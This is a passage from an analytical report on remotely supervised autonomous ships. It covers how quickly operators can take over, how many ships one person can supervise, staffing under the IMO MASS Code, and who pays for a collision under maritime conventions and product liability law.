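| Question | Evidence to request | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| How long does the operator need, and how long can the ship wait? | Timed trials with ordinary shift staff for each part of the voyage, using the slowest results | 8.7.4 |
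| Which combinations of minor faults take the ship outside its envelope? | A written list, with trials of the likeliest combinations | 8.3, 18.2.4 |
| Can operators tell when the software is wrong? | Results from simulated encounters with deliberate errors | 10.4, 10.7 |
| Does a serious alert reach the master at any hour? | An unannounced test during a break or shift change | 13.3.9 |
| Does the override work if the navigation computer freezes? | A trial at sea with the computer deliberately disabled | 16.5 |
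| What happens if the link fails halfway through an override? | A trial that cuts the link at that moment | 16.5, 18.2.5 |
| What could disable every link at once? | An analysis of weather, shared power supplies, antennas and network providers | 7.9, 17.2 |
| Is each fallback state safe where the ship would use it? | Trials and a risk assessment for each part of the route, including traffic | 8.4 |
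| Can the operator and master act without a manager's permission? | Written authority, and interviews with the night shift | 11.2.3.5, 14.2.1.6 |
| Could an investigator reconstruct a failed intervention? | A reconstruction of one trial from the logs alone, compared with a video of the control room | 9.10 |

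## How quickly one person can take over, and for how many ships

Researchers have timed people taking control of autonomous vessels, mostly in simulators, and at least one working centre lets one operator supervise two ships. The researchers' results help show what State A can reasonably expect of Captain Moreau and the operators.

Owners have good reasons to want each person to supervise more ships. Krogness lists lower costs and relief from a shortage of seafarers among the benefits, and cites a 2021 industry estimate that shipping would be about 89,000 officers short by 2026. The IMO's Code requires "ample time" to take control but sets no maximum number of ships per supervisor.

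### Taking over a canal ferry

*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) reports a study from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in Trondheim in which 32 people supervised a simulated passenger ferry. Sixteen were licensed navigators, and the other sixteen regularly played video games.

The simulated ferry was modelled on a real 8.4-metre ferry built to cross a 100-metre canal. It steered itself at 3 knots and stopped when a boat came within 40 metres. In the test, stopping for one boat left the ferry in the path of a second, a situation the software could not handle. The participant had to notice the danger, switch to manual control and steer clear with a joystick.

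The researchers varied the time available before the collision (20 or 60 seconds) and whether the console asked the participant to take over. Some participants watched one ferry among fewer than ten boats, and others watched three ferries among fifteen boats. The quiet period beforehand lasted 5 or 30 minutes. The table shows how often participants took control before the collision.

| Time available and warning | One ferry, light traffic | Three ferries, heavy traffic |
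|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds, with or without a warning | 100% | 100% |
| 20 seconds, with a warning | 100% | 75% |
| 20 seconds, without a warning | 75% | 0% |

Available time had the strongest effect, but the warning and the harder task also had statistically significant effects. The percentages are all multiples of 25, which suggests that each combination had only a few sessions. The 0% therefore shows that the combination is dangerous, but does not reliably estimate how often operators would fail. The three-ferry condition also had heavier traffic and made participants switch their main view between ferries, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difficulty came from the number of ferries alone.

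The researchers also applied a stricter standard than taking control before a collision. They checked whether both boats were still at a safe distance from the ferry when the participant took over, defining a safe distance as the combined length of the ferry and the boat, or about 15 metres. According to their statistical model, participants met this standard 69% of the time when they had 60 seconds and 20% of the time when they had 20 seconds. Three sessions ended in a collision after the participant had taken control.

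Navigators and gamers performed about equally well. This is weak evidence for dropping the sea-time requirement for a 10,000-ton cargo ship, because the joystick and small canal suited gamers and the task needed little of what officers learn at sea. A company that wants to hire people without sea time might still cite the result.

### Longer and shorter takeover times

Early experiments on highly automated inland vessels suggest that takeovers can last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios, according to *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025). Car drivers usually take over much faster. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of driving research, found an overall average of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A driver is already in the car and facing the road, but a remote operator may first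 have to work out which ship needs help and where it is. Rules based on drivers' reaction times would therefore give operators too little time.

A master who is away from the controls needs longer still. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, a Gdynia Maritime University study, surveyed 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge. On average, they estimated that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes to get there and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. Nine said five minutes, and the longest estimate was ten. More experienced masters did not report shorter times.

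The masters also recalled their most stressful call, in which they had an average of 8.1 minutes to respond and took 3.1. These figures are from memory. They also include the walk to the bridge, so they probably overstate the time for someone already at a console, though they may understate it for a master on call at home.

The survey also supports keeping an operator awake at the console even if the master is on call. Of 37 masters who described their most stressful call, 27 said the officer on watch had handed over effectively, but only 18 said the bridge's alarms and messages had been effective. A remote master with no operator to brief them would have to rely on the alarms and messages alone.

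### What simulators cannot show

Cheng and colleagues told participants to keep watching the screens and made sure they could see and hear the takeover request. This was sensible for measuring how people respond to a danger, but it meant the study mostly did not test operators who are looking at their phones or making coffee. The longest quiet period was only 30 minutes. An operator five hours into an uneventful night shift, after a hundred similar shifts, may be much less alert than a volunteer who expects something to happen.

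On the other hand, trained operators might outperform the volunteers because they would know their own consoles well. These results don't show which effect is larger. The researchers say further work should explore how behaviour differs between virtual and real environments, and they had not yet checked their results against operations with the real ferry.

How quickly an operator must take over also depends on the vessel's size. A small ferry at 3 knots can stop or turn within a short distance, but a 140-metre cargo ship needs much more room. Taking over within sixty seconds may be soon enough for the ferry but far too late for Moreau's ship.

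Researchers also lack a common way to compare results. *A Systematic Analysis of Measurement Methods for Human Factors in Remote Shipping* (2026) calls for robust tests and standard procedures to compare how well remote operators and navigators aboard understand a ship's situation. Centres could supply some of the missing evidence by timing every real takeover, including those that end well.

### How much of six minutes is left

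The measured times become more useful when set against a particular encounter. Suppose that the example ship and another cargo ship are heading towards each other at 12 knots each, so the distance between them closes at 24 knots. The software detects the other ship 4 nautical miles away, and the last safe moment to turn is when they are 1.5 miles apart. The time between the two points is:

(4 − 1.5) ÷ 24 = 0.104 hours, or 6.25 minutes

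The operator gets only part of this time. Suppose the software spends 60 seconds trying to resolve the encounter before asking for help. The alert and the operator's reply then take another 30 seconds to pass through the data link, the console and the ship's controls. These figures are invented, but every system will have some delay. Here, the operator has 4 minutes 45 seconds left to take over.

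| Person taking over | Time needed | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|
| Operator already at the console | 20 seconds | 4 minutes 25 seconds |
| Operator awake but busy with another task | 1 minute | 3 minutes 45 seconds |
| Master with the average emergency time in the Gdynia survey | 2.9 minutes | About 1 minute 50 seconds |
| Master who needs five minutes | 5 minutes | 15 seconds too late |
| Slowest master in the survey | 10 minutes | 5 minutes 15 seconds too late |

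The 20-second figure is optimistic, since the inland experiments suggest longer times. The one-minute figure is Rødseth and colleagues' rough illustration for someone in that position.

The result depends heavily on when the software detects the other ship. Each nautical mile closer the ship is when detected leaves two and a half minutes less to respond. If rain cuts the detection distance to 3 miles, only 2 minutes 15 seconds remain after the same delays. The operator at the console can still take over in time, but the average master in the survey arrives too late. The Company could gain time more cheaply by fitting a better radar, or by setting the software to alert the operator sooner, than by training people to react a few seconds faster. However, more of the earlier alerts will turn out to be unnecessary, and operators may start to ignore them.

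In the case in the table's first row, an operator supervising several ships will miss the last safe turn if another ship occupies them for more than 4 minutes 25 seconds after the alert.

### One operator with several ships

The Norwegian firm Massterly is gradually increasing the number of ships each operator supervises. According to WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, in July 2025 the firm received approval to operate one vessel from shore, and that October it received approval to assign two to each operator. In February 2026 it began a trial with three: the container ship Yara Birkeland and the electric vessels Marit and Therese. On the first shift, one person ashore coordinated with bridge teams aboard the ships.

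Those bridge teams make the trial safer but limit what it can prove. If two ships had needed help at once, people aboard could have dealt with one of them. A successful trial would therefore show that one person can follow three ships and communicate with their crews, but not that the same person could handle three ships with no crew aboard.

Long ocean passages would be a sensible place to start having one operator supervise several uncrewed ships, because traffic is usually light there and the software can often wait longer for help. That operator might need to concentrate on a single ship as it approaches port.

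A simple calculation shows how quickly the workload can grow. Suppose each ship needs the operator's attention 2% of the time, or about half an hour a day, and each ship's needs are independent of the others'. With six ships, the possibilities are:

- No ship needs attention: 0.98⁶, or 88.58% of the time.
- Exactly one does: 6 × 0.02 × 0.98⁵, or 10.85%.
- Two or more do: the remaining 0.57%.

An overlap of 0.57% is about 50 hours a year. With three ships instead of six, the overlap falls to 0.12%, or about 10 hours. Halving the number of ships cuts the overlap by almost four-fifths because six ships form 15 possible pairs and three ships form only three.

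The fifty hours of overlap a year would come in short pieces. If each problem lasted ten minutes, two problems would overlap for five minutes on average, so the operator would face roughly 600 overlaps a year, or more than one a day. In over half of them, the second ship would have to wait longer than 4 minutes 25 seconds if the operator finished with the first ship before turning to it. Most problems would be less urgent than two ships meeting head-on, and a good operator would interrupt a minor task to deal with a serious one. Still, the Company could not claim that such an overlap was a rare event.

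The 2% is an assumption. If each ship needed attention 4% of the time, an operator with six ships would have nearly 190 hours a year when two or more needed it at once. The Company can estimate the true percentage from its own logs, and should do so separately for open sea and busy waters.

### Sharing the ships between two operators

If two operators each supervise three ships and never help each other, one or the other will have two or more problems at once for about 21 hours a year. The Company could instead have the same two operators share all six ships, without employing more people. They would then be short-handed only when at least three ships need attention at once, which happens for about 1.3 hours a year on the same assumptions.

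When two operators share six ships, both must know all six, and each may assume that the other has noticed an alert. The centre can avoid this confusion by assigning each ship to one operator and naming a colleague to take over if that operator is busy. When the colleague takes over, the console should show the change so that both know who is in charge.

In the SEAMLESS design that Krogness describes, another crew takes over some of the ships. This works only if that crew is free and has enough information to take over in time. A crew already supervising six ships of its own might not be able to help much.

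### Storms and lost links

The calculations so far assume that ships run into trouble independently of one another, which is often false at sea. A storm can affect every ship in an area, a satellite fault can interrupt all their links, and a bad software update can introduce the same error throughout a fleet. A power cut at the centre would affect all the ships it supervises, wherever they are.

Suppose that each of the six ships still needs attention 2% of the time, but half of that time comes from shared events that affect all six at once, and the other half is independent. Two or more ships would then need attention at once for about 100 hours a year, twice as many as before. More importantly, all six would need attention together for about 88 of those hours, compared with two thousandths of a second a year if all their problems were independent.

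Having fewer ships per operator would then do much less to prevent overlaps. With three ships, the annual total would fall only from about 100 hours to about 90, because a storm that affects six ships also affects any three of them. The operator would at least have two ships waiting instead of five. Two operators sharing the six ships would not solve the problem either, since all six would need help and only two could get it immediately.

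The Company needs other protections against events that affect several ships at once. It could spread its ships across different sea areas and satellite networks, install software updates on one ship at a time, and keep extra staff on call when the forecast is bad. It also needs fallback states that all the ships can safely enter together. For example, slowing down after losing a link may be safe for one ship but dangerous if six ships do it in the same channel.

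The end of an outage could also be difficult, because six ships might reconnect within a minute and all send their stored alerts when the operator knows least about where they are. A test that cuts the link to only one ship would not reveal this problem.

IMO's Code covers some of these dangers. Connectivity should allow for limits such as the weather (17.2.4), the centre should have alerts for its own power, communication and software failures (13.4.1.5), and a failure of the centre should not leave its ships in an unsafe state (18.2.2). Abnormal situations that concern more than one ship should count as alarms (13.4.4). But the Code does not include a requirement to calculate how often such situations will occur, or to have enough staff to deal with several ships at once.

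### The staffing rules

The Code regulates staffing ship by ship. Each ship should have a minimum safe manning document, and the centre should have one for every ship it operates (5.9.2 to 5.9.4). An official who reads only one document could be misled, because six documents might each call for one remote operator and the Company might intend the same person to fill all six posts.

The joint plan for a centre with several ships, which the Code calls a "MASS ROC Master Plan", should prevent this. It covers the whole centre's work, not just the master's. State A has to approve the plan, so it can see what else the operator of its ship has to do if it asks for the complete plan rather than approving only the page about its own ship.

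Several other provisions affect what the plan should contain:

- Staffing levels should take account of degraded states, fallback states and emergencies as well as normal operation (5.9.6).
- The centre should have enough qualified operators for every watch, and they should have time to understand the situation before starting one (14.2.2.3).
- Watchkeeping duties should help people stay attentive (14.3).
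- The Company should keep records showing that it has followed the manning documents (5.9.5).

The third provision is a reason to doubt that one ship per operator is always safest. Someone who watches a single ship cross an empty ocean may have too little to do. Cheng and colleagues suggest that designers consider giving operators suitable activities to keep them alert. A second ship might do this, but a task that the operator can drop immediately would be safer.

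Adding a ship can invalidate the earlier approval. Paragraph 6.4.2 gives the example of a centre whose operators are approved to control one ship. If the centre adds a second, the flag State may need to review the original assumptions. State A should apply this to every later addition too. Otherwise, a centre that passed a careful review with two ships could grow to six without anyone examining the additions closely. In the independent example, a second ship creates about 3.5 hours of overlap a year, while a sixth adds about 16.

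Consoles that show alerts for several ships should sort them by ship and let the operator delegate the alerts for selected ships to another console (13.4.2). This is useful only if someone qualified is at the other console, so the software should prompt the second operator to accept the ship and keep the alerts on the first console until that person does. Delegating alerts does not transfer command, which remains with the master.

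The master is harder to replace. Under paragraph 13.4.3, "dedicated human operators, including the master" should be able to take control in an emergency until it is over. Suppose Moreau commands six ships and one catches fire. If Moreau is dedicated to that ship, someone else should command the other five. Five handovers, each with a proper briefing, could easily take longer than the fire lasts.

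A centre whose masters command several ships should therefore have a relief master on every shift, who follows all the ships from the start and can accept command quickly. Employing a relief master reduces the savings from supervising many ships, but the Company has too few people if it can afford the arrangement only by assuming that nothing will go wrong on two ships at once.

### Responsibility for a ship that has to wait

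These figures help determine what one person can fairly be held responsible for. They do not set one maximum number of ships for all conditions, because two ships in a strait may be more work than six in mid-ocean.

It is reasonable to expect a response from an operator who has one ship, a clear warning and four minutes to act. The Trondheim results suggest that even an attentive operator would probably fail with three ships, 20 seconds and no warning. Holding that operator responsible would not make the ships safer. The Company should have provided an earlier warning or assigned fewer ships.

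When two problems arise at once, the operator should be responsible for choosing sensibly between them, given what the screens showed at the time. An operator who ignores an approaching ferry to correct a minor engine setting has chosen poorly. But the operator should not be responsible for being unable to handle two urgent problems at once, because the Company decided how many ships to assign and could have calculated how often this would happen.

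State A can make this division clear before the voyage. The centre's plan should state how many ships each operator may supervise in each part of a voyage, how long a second ship can safely wait, and who will take it over. If the named person does not accept the ship within that time, it should enter its fallback state. The operator should also be able to refuse another ship without asking a manager, and the centre should log each refusal.

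The logs would limit how far operators could use such a plan to excuse their mistakes, which a company might raise as an objection. They would show which ships had needed attention, when the alerts had arrived and what the operator had been doing. If Moreau's operator had already spent six minutes dealing with a fire on another ship when the example ship sent its alert, investigators should find out who was supposed to take over the example ship and whether that person was on duty.

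## Who pays when a supervised ship causes damage

The owner of the other vessel needs compensation from someone who is both legally liable and able to pay. Working out which colleague should have taken over the example ship does not provide that compensation, and Captain Moreau cannot pay for a ship on a salary.

Suppose the collision causes 9 million special drawing rights (SDR) of property damage, 7 million to the other vessel and 2 million to its cargo. The SDR is the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, and maritime treaties use it so that their amounts do not depend on one country's currency. The Company owns the example ship, and the specialist firm that runs the centre employs Moreau and the operator. In the simplest version, the operator saw the other vessel and had the time and working controls to avoid it, but turned the wrong way.

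### Fault under the 1910 Collision Convention

Many maritime countries, though not the United States, decide collision claims under a convention signed in Brussels in 1910. Assume that it binds both ships' flag States and State C. Liability then follows fault:

- If one vessel was at fault, that vessel's side pays (article 3).
- If both were at fault, each pays in proportion to its fault, or half each if a court cannot establish the proportions (article 4).
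- If the collision was accidental, or its cause remains in doubt, each side bears its own loss (article 2).

The convention refers to the fault of the vessel, not of a person. The Comité Maritime International, an association that works to make maritime law uniform, had a group examine how the convention applies to autonomous ships. CMI (2025) reports the group's general view that such a ship is a "vessel" whether a person ashore or software is steering. The operator's wrong turn is therefore the example ship's fault, and the other owner need not prove that Moreau personally did anything wrong. If the other vessel had also kept a poor lookout, a court might assign it 20% of the fault, which would reduce the Company's liability from 9 million to 7.2 million.

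Proving even a simple mistake requires the centre's records. The convention allows two years to sue, but the MASS Code requires data to be kept for only 30 days and gives the other owner no right to see it. A careful lawyer would demand within days that the Company keep everything. Someone in CMI's group suggested rules on disclosing documents after collisions that involve AI, and the participants agreed that investigators need systems whose decisions they can explain in order to divide fault fairly.

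Article 6 abolishes legal presumptions of fault. According to the group, State C would breach the convention by enacting a law that presumes autonomous ships are at fault. But if a ship turned sharply towards a nearby ship for no visible reason, a judge may still infer from the facts that something was wrong with it.

The American rule in *The Pennsylvania* presumes that a ship's breach of a rule contributed to a collision unless the ship proves that it could not have. Whether a court applies this presumption can decide a case. UK P&I Club's *Jurisprudence on Interpretation of the 1910 Collision Convention* describes a 2005 ruling in which a US district court declined to apply it. The court held that American courts will generally apply the 1910 convention to collisions in international waters between ships of signatory States.

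### The owner's liability for people ashore

The Company is vicariously liable for the operator's mistake, so it must pay for the damage. In many countries, this liability also covers mistakes by outsiders who provide services to the ship, though often only if the owner has some insight into or control over their work.

CMI's *Summary of the research of the Comité Maritime International* (2024), a paper for IMO's Legal Committee, concludes that shipowners would normally be vicariously liable for remote operators. The operators' location is not decisive. Allowing owners to escape liability for navigation by contracting it out would be a major change in maritime law.

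The rule on pilots supports holding the Company liable for damage the centre causes. Under article 5 of the 1910 convention, a ship is liable for a collision that its pilot caused, even if the law required it to take a pilot. It would be strange if the Company were liable for a pilot whom State C imposed on it but not for a centre that it chose and pays. CMI's group saw no difficulty in applying the article to pilots who guide a single ship from shore, but thought that coastal States should assume more responsibility if they began to coordinate all the ships in an area, as air traffic controllers do with aircraft.

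An owner's vicarious liability is harder to justify when the business at fault is less involved in steering the ship. A satellite company, shipyard or software developer can cause a collision without taking part in the voyage, and the owner is not normally liable for their mistakes. CMI suggests that neither the owner nor the operator may have been able to foresee a data link failing without warning. Owners might therefore be liable for less when the crew is ashore than when it is aboard.

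That would be a poor result for the other vessel, since the ship depends on the link only because the Company moved the master ashore. However, the Company could foresee that the link would fail one day, even if not when. If the ship then stopped in the path of traffic because the Company chose its fallback state badly, a court could find that choice negligent. The other vessel's owner would not have to show that anyone was to blame for the failed link.

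The Company may be able to recover its payment from the specialist firm, depending on their contract. The other owner does not have to wait while they argue about it.

### Oil spills and the word "operator"

If the collision also spills the ship's fuel oil, claims for the pollution are easier to prove. Under the Bunkers Convention of 2001, the shipowner must pay for this pollution without proof of fault, subject to narrow exceptions. One exception covers damage caused wholly by a government's negligence in maintaining lights or other navigational aids. The owner of an uncrewed ship might try to extend it to a faulty State-run positioning signal. Ships above 1,000 gross tonnage must carry insurance for this liability, and claimants may sue the insurer directly. State C can therefore recover its clean-up costs without finding out whether a person or software was steering.

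If the example ship were an oil tanker, the 1992 Civil Liability Convention would apply to its cargo. The registered owner would again be liable without fault, but this treaty also bars pollution claims against most of the people who helped run the ship, unless they caused the damage intentionally or recklessly.

Both treaties mention the "operator" of the ship, as does the convention that caps shipowners' liability. None of them defines the word. Vio and Pepłowska-Dąbrowska (2024), in *Regulatory Approach to Remote Operator and Remote Operations Center*, warn against assuming that a "remote operator" must be one because the words are similar. The stakes for the specialist firm differ from treaty to treaty:

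| Treaty | If the firm is the ship's "operator" | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Bunkers Convention | It is liable for fuel pollution without fault, along with the owner | Claimants must rely on national law to sue it |
| Civil Liability Convention (tankers) | Claimants generally cannot sue it for pollution | It may still have protection as the owner's agent or as someone performing services for the ship |
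| Limitation convention | It can cap what it pays | It can do so only if the shipowner is responsible for its acts |

The specialist firm would prefer to be classed as an operator after a collision but not after a fuel spill. Its contract with the Company cannot settle whether it is an operator, because the claimants did not sign that contract.

The protection for pollution victims also has a gap that will matter more as ships change fuels. In April 2026, IMO's Legal Committee confirmed that no equivalent international regime covers ammonia, hydrogen or methanol used as ship fuel, according to LISCR (2026), the company that runs Liberia's ship registry. If the example ship ran on ammonia, State C would have to prove fault under national law, unless its own legislation were stricter.

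### The cap on property claims

The shipowner's cap comes from a treaty known as the LLMC. IMO's *Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims (LLMC)* gives the property limit for a mid-sized ship under the 1996 protocol as 1 million SDR plus 400 SDR for each ton above 2,000. UK P&I Club, an insurer owned by shipowners, says amendments that took effect in June 2015 raised the limits by 51% after several costly fuel spills.

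For the example ship, the calculation is:

1,510,000 + (8,000 × 604) = 6,342,000 SDR

The property claims come to 9 million, so the claimants receive about 70% of their losses. The other vessel's owner gets 4.93 million of its 7 million, and the cargo owners get 1.41 million of their 2 million. The claimants or their insurers bear the remaining 2.66 million, unless they can find a defendant who cannot use the cap.

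Claims for death and injury have a separate, larger limit, which for this ship is 12.68 million SDR. If the four people rescued from the other vessel were hurt, their claims would be paid from that money first and would reduce the property fund only if that money ran out. Claims for cleaning up spilled fuel may have to share the property fund. One million SDR of such claims would reduce every property claimant's share from 70% to 63%.

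The cap also limits the effect of arguments about blame. If the other vessel was 20% at fault, the Company is liable for 7.2 million SDR but still pays only 6.34 million. The Company's payment falls only if the other vessel's share of the fault exceeds about 30%. Below that point, disputes about what the operator saw do not change the payment.

If the example ship was damaged too, the court subtracts the Company's own claim from its debt before applying the cap. If the Company lost 1 million and the other vessel was 20% at fault, the other side owes the Company 200,000. This reduces the Company's debt from 7.2 million to 7 million, and the Company then pays the full 6.34 million. If the court applied the cap first, the Company could pay 6.34 million and still collect its 200,000.

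### When the cap falls away

An owner loses the cap only if the claimant proves a "personal act or omission" by which the owner either meant to cause the loss or acted recklessly, knowing that the loss was likely. Steamship Mutual, another shipowners' insurer, quotes this test.

The word "personal" means that a company does not lose the right to limit its liability merely because it is vicariously liable for someone else's fault. If Moreau had been drunk, Moreau might lose that right, but the Company would not. Courts look at the conduct of people senior enough for their decisions to count as the company's own. The Company might lose the right if its managing director knew that the override had failed in each of the last three trials and sent the ship into a busy strait anyway.

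Even then, the claimant has to prove knowledge that a loss of this kind was probable. If an operator with six ships faces two problems at once about 600 times a year, the Company's directors may know that figure. But very few overlaps lead to a collision, so the figure alone would not remove the cap. The claimant could still use it to show that the Company was negligent in its staffing.

Remote supervision may make the test easier to meet, even though its wording has not changed. Directors of a conventional shipping company rarely take part in decisions on the bridge. In a centre, a director can watch the same screens as the master, and messages between them leave a record. If a director told Moreau to keep going after a warning, the claimants would have better evidence than they usually get.

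### Whether the centre and the software maker can use the cap

The cap protects owners, charterers, managers and operators of the ship, as well as anyone for whose "act, neglect or default" the shipowner is responsible. A remote operator employed by the Company would have this protection, just as an officer aboard would. It is less certain whether the cap protects the specialist firm and its staff.

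The closest case concerns the *Stema Barge II*, a barge without an engine that dragged its anchor in a storm and damaged an electricity cable between England and France. Stema UK had put two employees aboard to work the anchor and other machinery, while a third supervised them from shore. A judge first allowed the company to cap its liability as an operator, reasoning that people who physically operate an unmanned vessel have some management and control of it. The English Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2021, holding that an operator must have a role in managing or controlling the vessel beyond working its machinery or supplying people to work it. The court saw no reason to define "operator" differently for unmanned ships.

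Vio and Pepłowska-Dąbrowska conclude that remote centres are unlikely to qualify as operators, because they will probably not run a ship's commercial, technical and crewing affairs. That seems right for a firm that supplies only consoles and staff. A firm that chooses the master, sets the crew's qualifications and runs its own safety management system has a stronger case for being the operator. In an Australian case that Vio and Pepłowska-Dąbrowska discuss, the Federal Court held that employing a crew was not enough to make a company the operator, and gave more weight to who controlled the identity and qualifications of the master and crew.

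If the specialist firm is not an operator, it is protected only if the Company is responsible for its acts. Vio and Pepłowska-Dąbrowska consider it unclear whether the Company is responsible when the firm is an independent contractor, because each country has its own rules on vicarious liability. The convention's drafting history supports both answers. The drafters widened the list of protected people, but rejected a proposal to include everyone who provides services in direct connection with a ship's navigation.

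For collisions, the rule on pilots and CMI's view of remote navigation support holding the Company responsible. The specialist firm could then use the cap, and the firm and the Company together would owe at most 6.34 million SDR for the property damage. If a court instead treated the firm as a contractor the Company was not responsible for, the claimants could not claim against the Company for the operator's mistake. They could sue the firm for the full 9 million, but it might have few assets to pay with.

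Vio and Pepłowska-Dąbrowska would prefer governments to decide whether the liability cap should cover all remote operators, partly because a cap would help centres buy affordable insurance. Extending the cap to them would be sensible if the amendment also stated that the shipowner is liable for the operators. Otherwise, it would protect the centre without ensuring that anyone able to pay for the damage would be liable.

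The software maker cannot use the cap because it is not an owner, manager or operator, and because the Company is not normally responsible for its mistakes. Shipyards and equipment manufacturers are in the same position. A claimant who has received 6.34 million from the Company therefore has a reason to pursue the software maker for the remaining 2.66 million, if there is a legal basis for it.

### A software defect instead of a mistake

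In another version of this case, the operator does nothing wrong, but a hidden error in a software update makes the ship misjudge the other vessel's course. The maker tested the update by the accepted methods, the Company installed it correctly, and the console shows a normal picture until it is too late to turn.

Whether the operator was at fault depends partly on what the job required. An officer who uses an autopilot today must keep watching and intervene when necessary, so missing an obvious error is negligent. CMI argues that this changes if the ship's approval allows people to stop supervising until the system calls them. The legal position could therefore change several times in one voyage. If the software steered alone across the ocean and under supervision near the coast, missing the same warning might be negligent only near the coast. Operators may also have an excuse if the ship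 sends them false information.

CMI's group gives the example of a ship allowed to run on autopilot without a lookout as long as its radar shows nothing within five nautical miles. A collision while it had no lookout would raise most of the same liability questions as one involving a more technologically advanced ship.

If no person was at fault, the outcome depends on how a court interprets "fault of the vessel". In most countries, judges assume that fault involves someone who could and should have acted differently. Under the English doctrine of inevitable accident, a defendant is not liable if reasonable care could not have prevented the loss. On that reading, the other vessel's owner receives nothing from the Company.

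French law and the systems derived from it more readily accept that an object can be at fault, in the sense of being defective. Some countries already count a vessel's hidden defects as its fault under the 1910 convention. CMI's group thought that the convention would be "MASS-proof" if courts accepted that a defective ship can be at fault, because the convention's text does not refer to human fault.

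The table shows the effect of this choice in millions of SDR, assuming the example ship itself is undamaged.

| What the court finds | Company's liability before the cap | Company pays | Left for the other side to bear or recover elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator alone was at fault | 9.00 | 6.34 | 2.66 |
| The other vessel was 40% at fault | 5.40 | 5.40 | 3.60 |
| The software was defective, and this counts as the ship's fault | 9.00 | 6.34 | 2.66 |
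| The software was defective, but no person was at fault and the defect does not count | 0 | 0 | 9.00 |

Equal division under article 4 applies only when both vessels were at fault. The group was asked whether an unidentified programming error would lead to a 50/50 split, and saw no reason not to apply the ordinary rule to autonomous ships. But if the court cannot tell why the ships collided, article 2 applies and each side bears its own loss.

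### What product liability adds

The other owner might seek compensation from the company that made the software. In many countries, a producer is liable for a defective product even without negligence. The claimant must still prove the defect and that it caused the loss. Some laws also excuse a producer if the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, a defence that could be important for software that learns from data.

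The European Union's revised product liability rules, Directive 2024/2853, expressly treat software as a product, whether installed in a machine or supplied over a network. They cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A court can order the producer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If a defect came from an update under the producer's control, the producer generally cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale. These provisions address the problems that CMI identifies in suing a distant developer.

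However, the directive is little help with the 9 million SDR. Only natural persons can claim under it, and it excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, such as a commercial vessel and its cargo. The vessel's owner would have to rely on other national law, which often means proving negligence. An injured sailor on the vessel could use the directive, and so could a family if the example ship had hit their yacht instead.

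The start date also matters, because software the maker sold in 2025 remains under the older rules. A later update may count as a new product if it changes the software substantially. Ships last for decades, so lawyers may argue for years about which version of a program was running and when it reached the market.

American maritime law gives businesses a broader right to compensation. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court accepted strict product liability as part of maritime law, but not for damage that a product does only to itself. An American court could therefore hold the maker strictly liable for damage to the other vessel, whereas the directive would give that vessel's owner no claim.

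The 1910 convention does not prevent a claim against a maker in addition to the owner. According to CMI's group, such claims are already possible after collisions between conventional ships but seem to be rare, perhaps because they are hard to win. The developer may have made the error years before the collision, and in some countries the time limit for suing may already have passed.

### Keep fault, make owners strictly liable, or charge the makers

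Governments could leave the fault rule alone and let courts adapt it, and CMI lists several ways courts could do so. A court could accept "anonymous" fault, where someone on the owner's side was evidently careless but nobody can identify the person. It could expect owners to test their systems more thoroughly, or treat a defect in the ship as fault. CMI's 2024 paper also suggests presuming fault and making the owner disprove it, which it considers may be compatible with the 1910 convention. However, the group that reported a year later said that a court may draw inferences from the evidence, but that a rule obliging it to presume fault is incompatible with article 6.

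If the standard of care were raised so high that the Company had to find errors the maker's specialists missed, liability for negligence would in effect be strict liability. CMI's group did not want the standard for autonomous ships to be much higher than for other ships. One suggestion was to ask what a "reasonable MASS" would have done, perhaps using IMO's Code as a guide.

Strict liability, which one State raised in May 2026 for ships with higher levels of autonomy, would be simpler for claimants because they would not have to trace an error through hundreds of developers. The argument for it is that the owner chose the technology, profits from it and is best placed to prevent accidents.

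The main objection to strict liability is that it would treat owners of autonomous ships less fairly than owners of crewed ones. If the example ship keeps its course and speed, as the collision regulations require, and a crewed vessel suddenly turns in front of it, the owner should not have to pay merely because the ship has no crew. A defence based on the other vessel's negligence would protect the owner in that case, but the owner would still have to prove things that competitors with crewed ships do not. Some owners may also adopt the technology because they cannot find enough seafarers, and would face a heavier burden for doing so. CMI adds that strict liability would give owners a reason to hide that software was steering.

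Defining which ships the rule covers would also be hard, because the same ship may switch from steering itself to being steered by a person within an hour. The finished Code does not grade ships by autonomy, so a law aimed at "higher levels" would need a new test. If the operator pressed the override ten seconds before impact, the Company would argue that a person was in control and that the ordinary fault rule applied.

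According to CMI's group, strict liability for collisions would conflict with the 1910 convention, so countries that are party to it would have to amend it. In 1997, IMO declined to develop a more general liability regime for ships. Strict liability would also not fully compensate the claimants unless governments changed the cap. In the defect case, it would raise the Company's payment from nothing to 6.34 million, but the claimants' losses are 9 million.

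The remaining option is to hold software makers liable. They can correct a defect across a whole fleet, and liability would give them a strong reason to find it before it causes damage. But their liability is not capped, so one error that caused ten collisions could bankrupt a small developer, while the shipowner, who benefits from the software, might pay nothing. Claimants would also have to work out whether the developer, the installer, the sensor manufacturer or the firm that supplied the update was responsible.

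The best of these choices is to treat a dangerous defect in the ship as the fault of the vessel. The other owner would then have one obvious defendant, whatever went wrong, and the Company could use its contracts to recover from the maker. In a version CMI describes, a ship is defective if it is less safe than the maritime world is entitled to expect. This is judged again at the start of each voyage, so a ship that was safe five years ago could become defective because its owner had not installed available updates. This reading fits the words of the 1910 convention and could apply equally to a conventional ship with a broken steering system, which largely answers the complaint about fairness. Its weakness is that courts in different countries need not adopt it.

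A national statute could settle who pays, at least within that country. *Remote Control and Autonomous Shipping*, a Swansea University study, concludes that the UK needs legislation to clarify collision liability, product liability and limitation.

### What insurers need to know

In practice, an insurer usually pays. Shipowners get liability insurance mainly from protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, which are mutual insurers that the owners control. Hull insurers often cover part of an owner's collision liability too.

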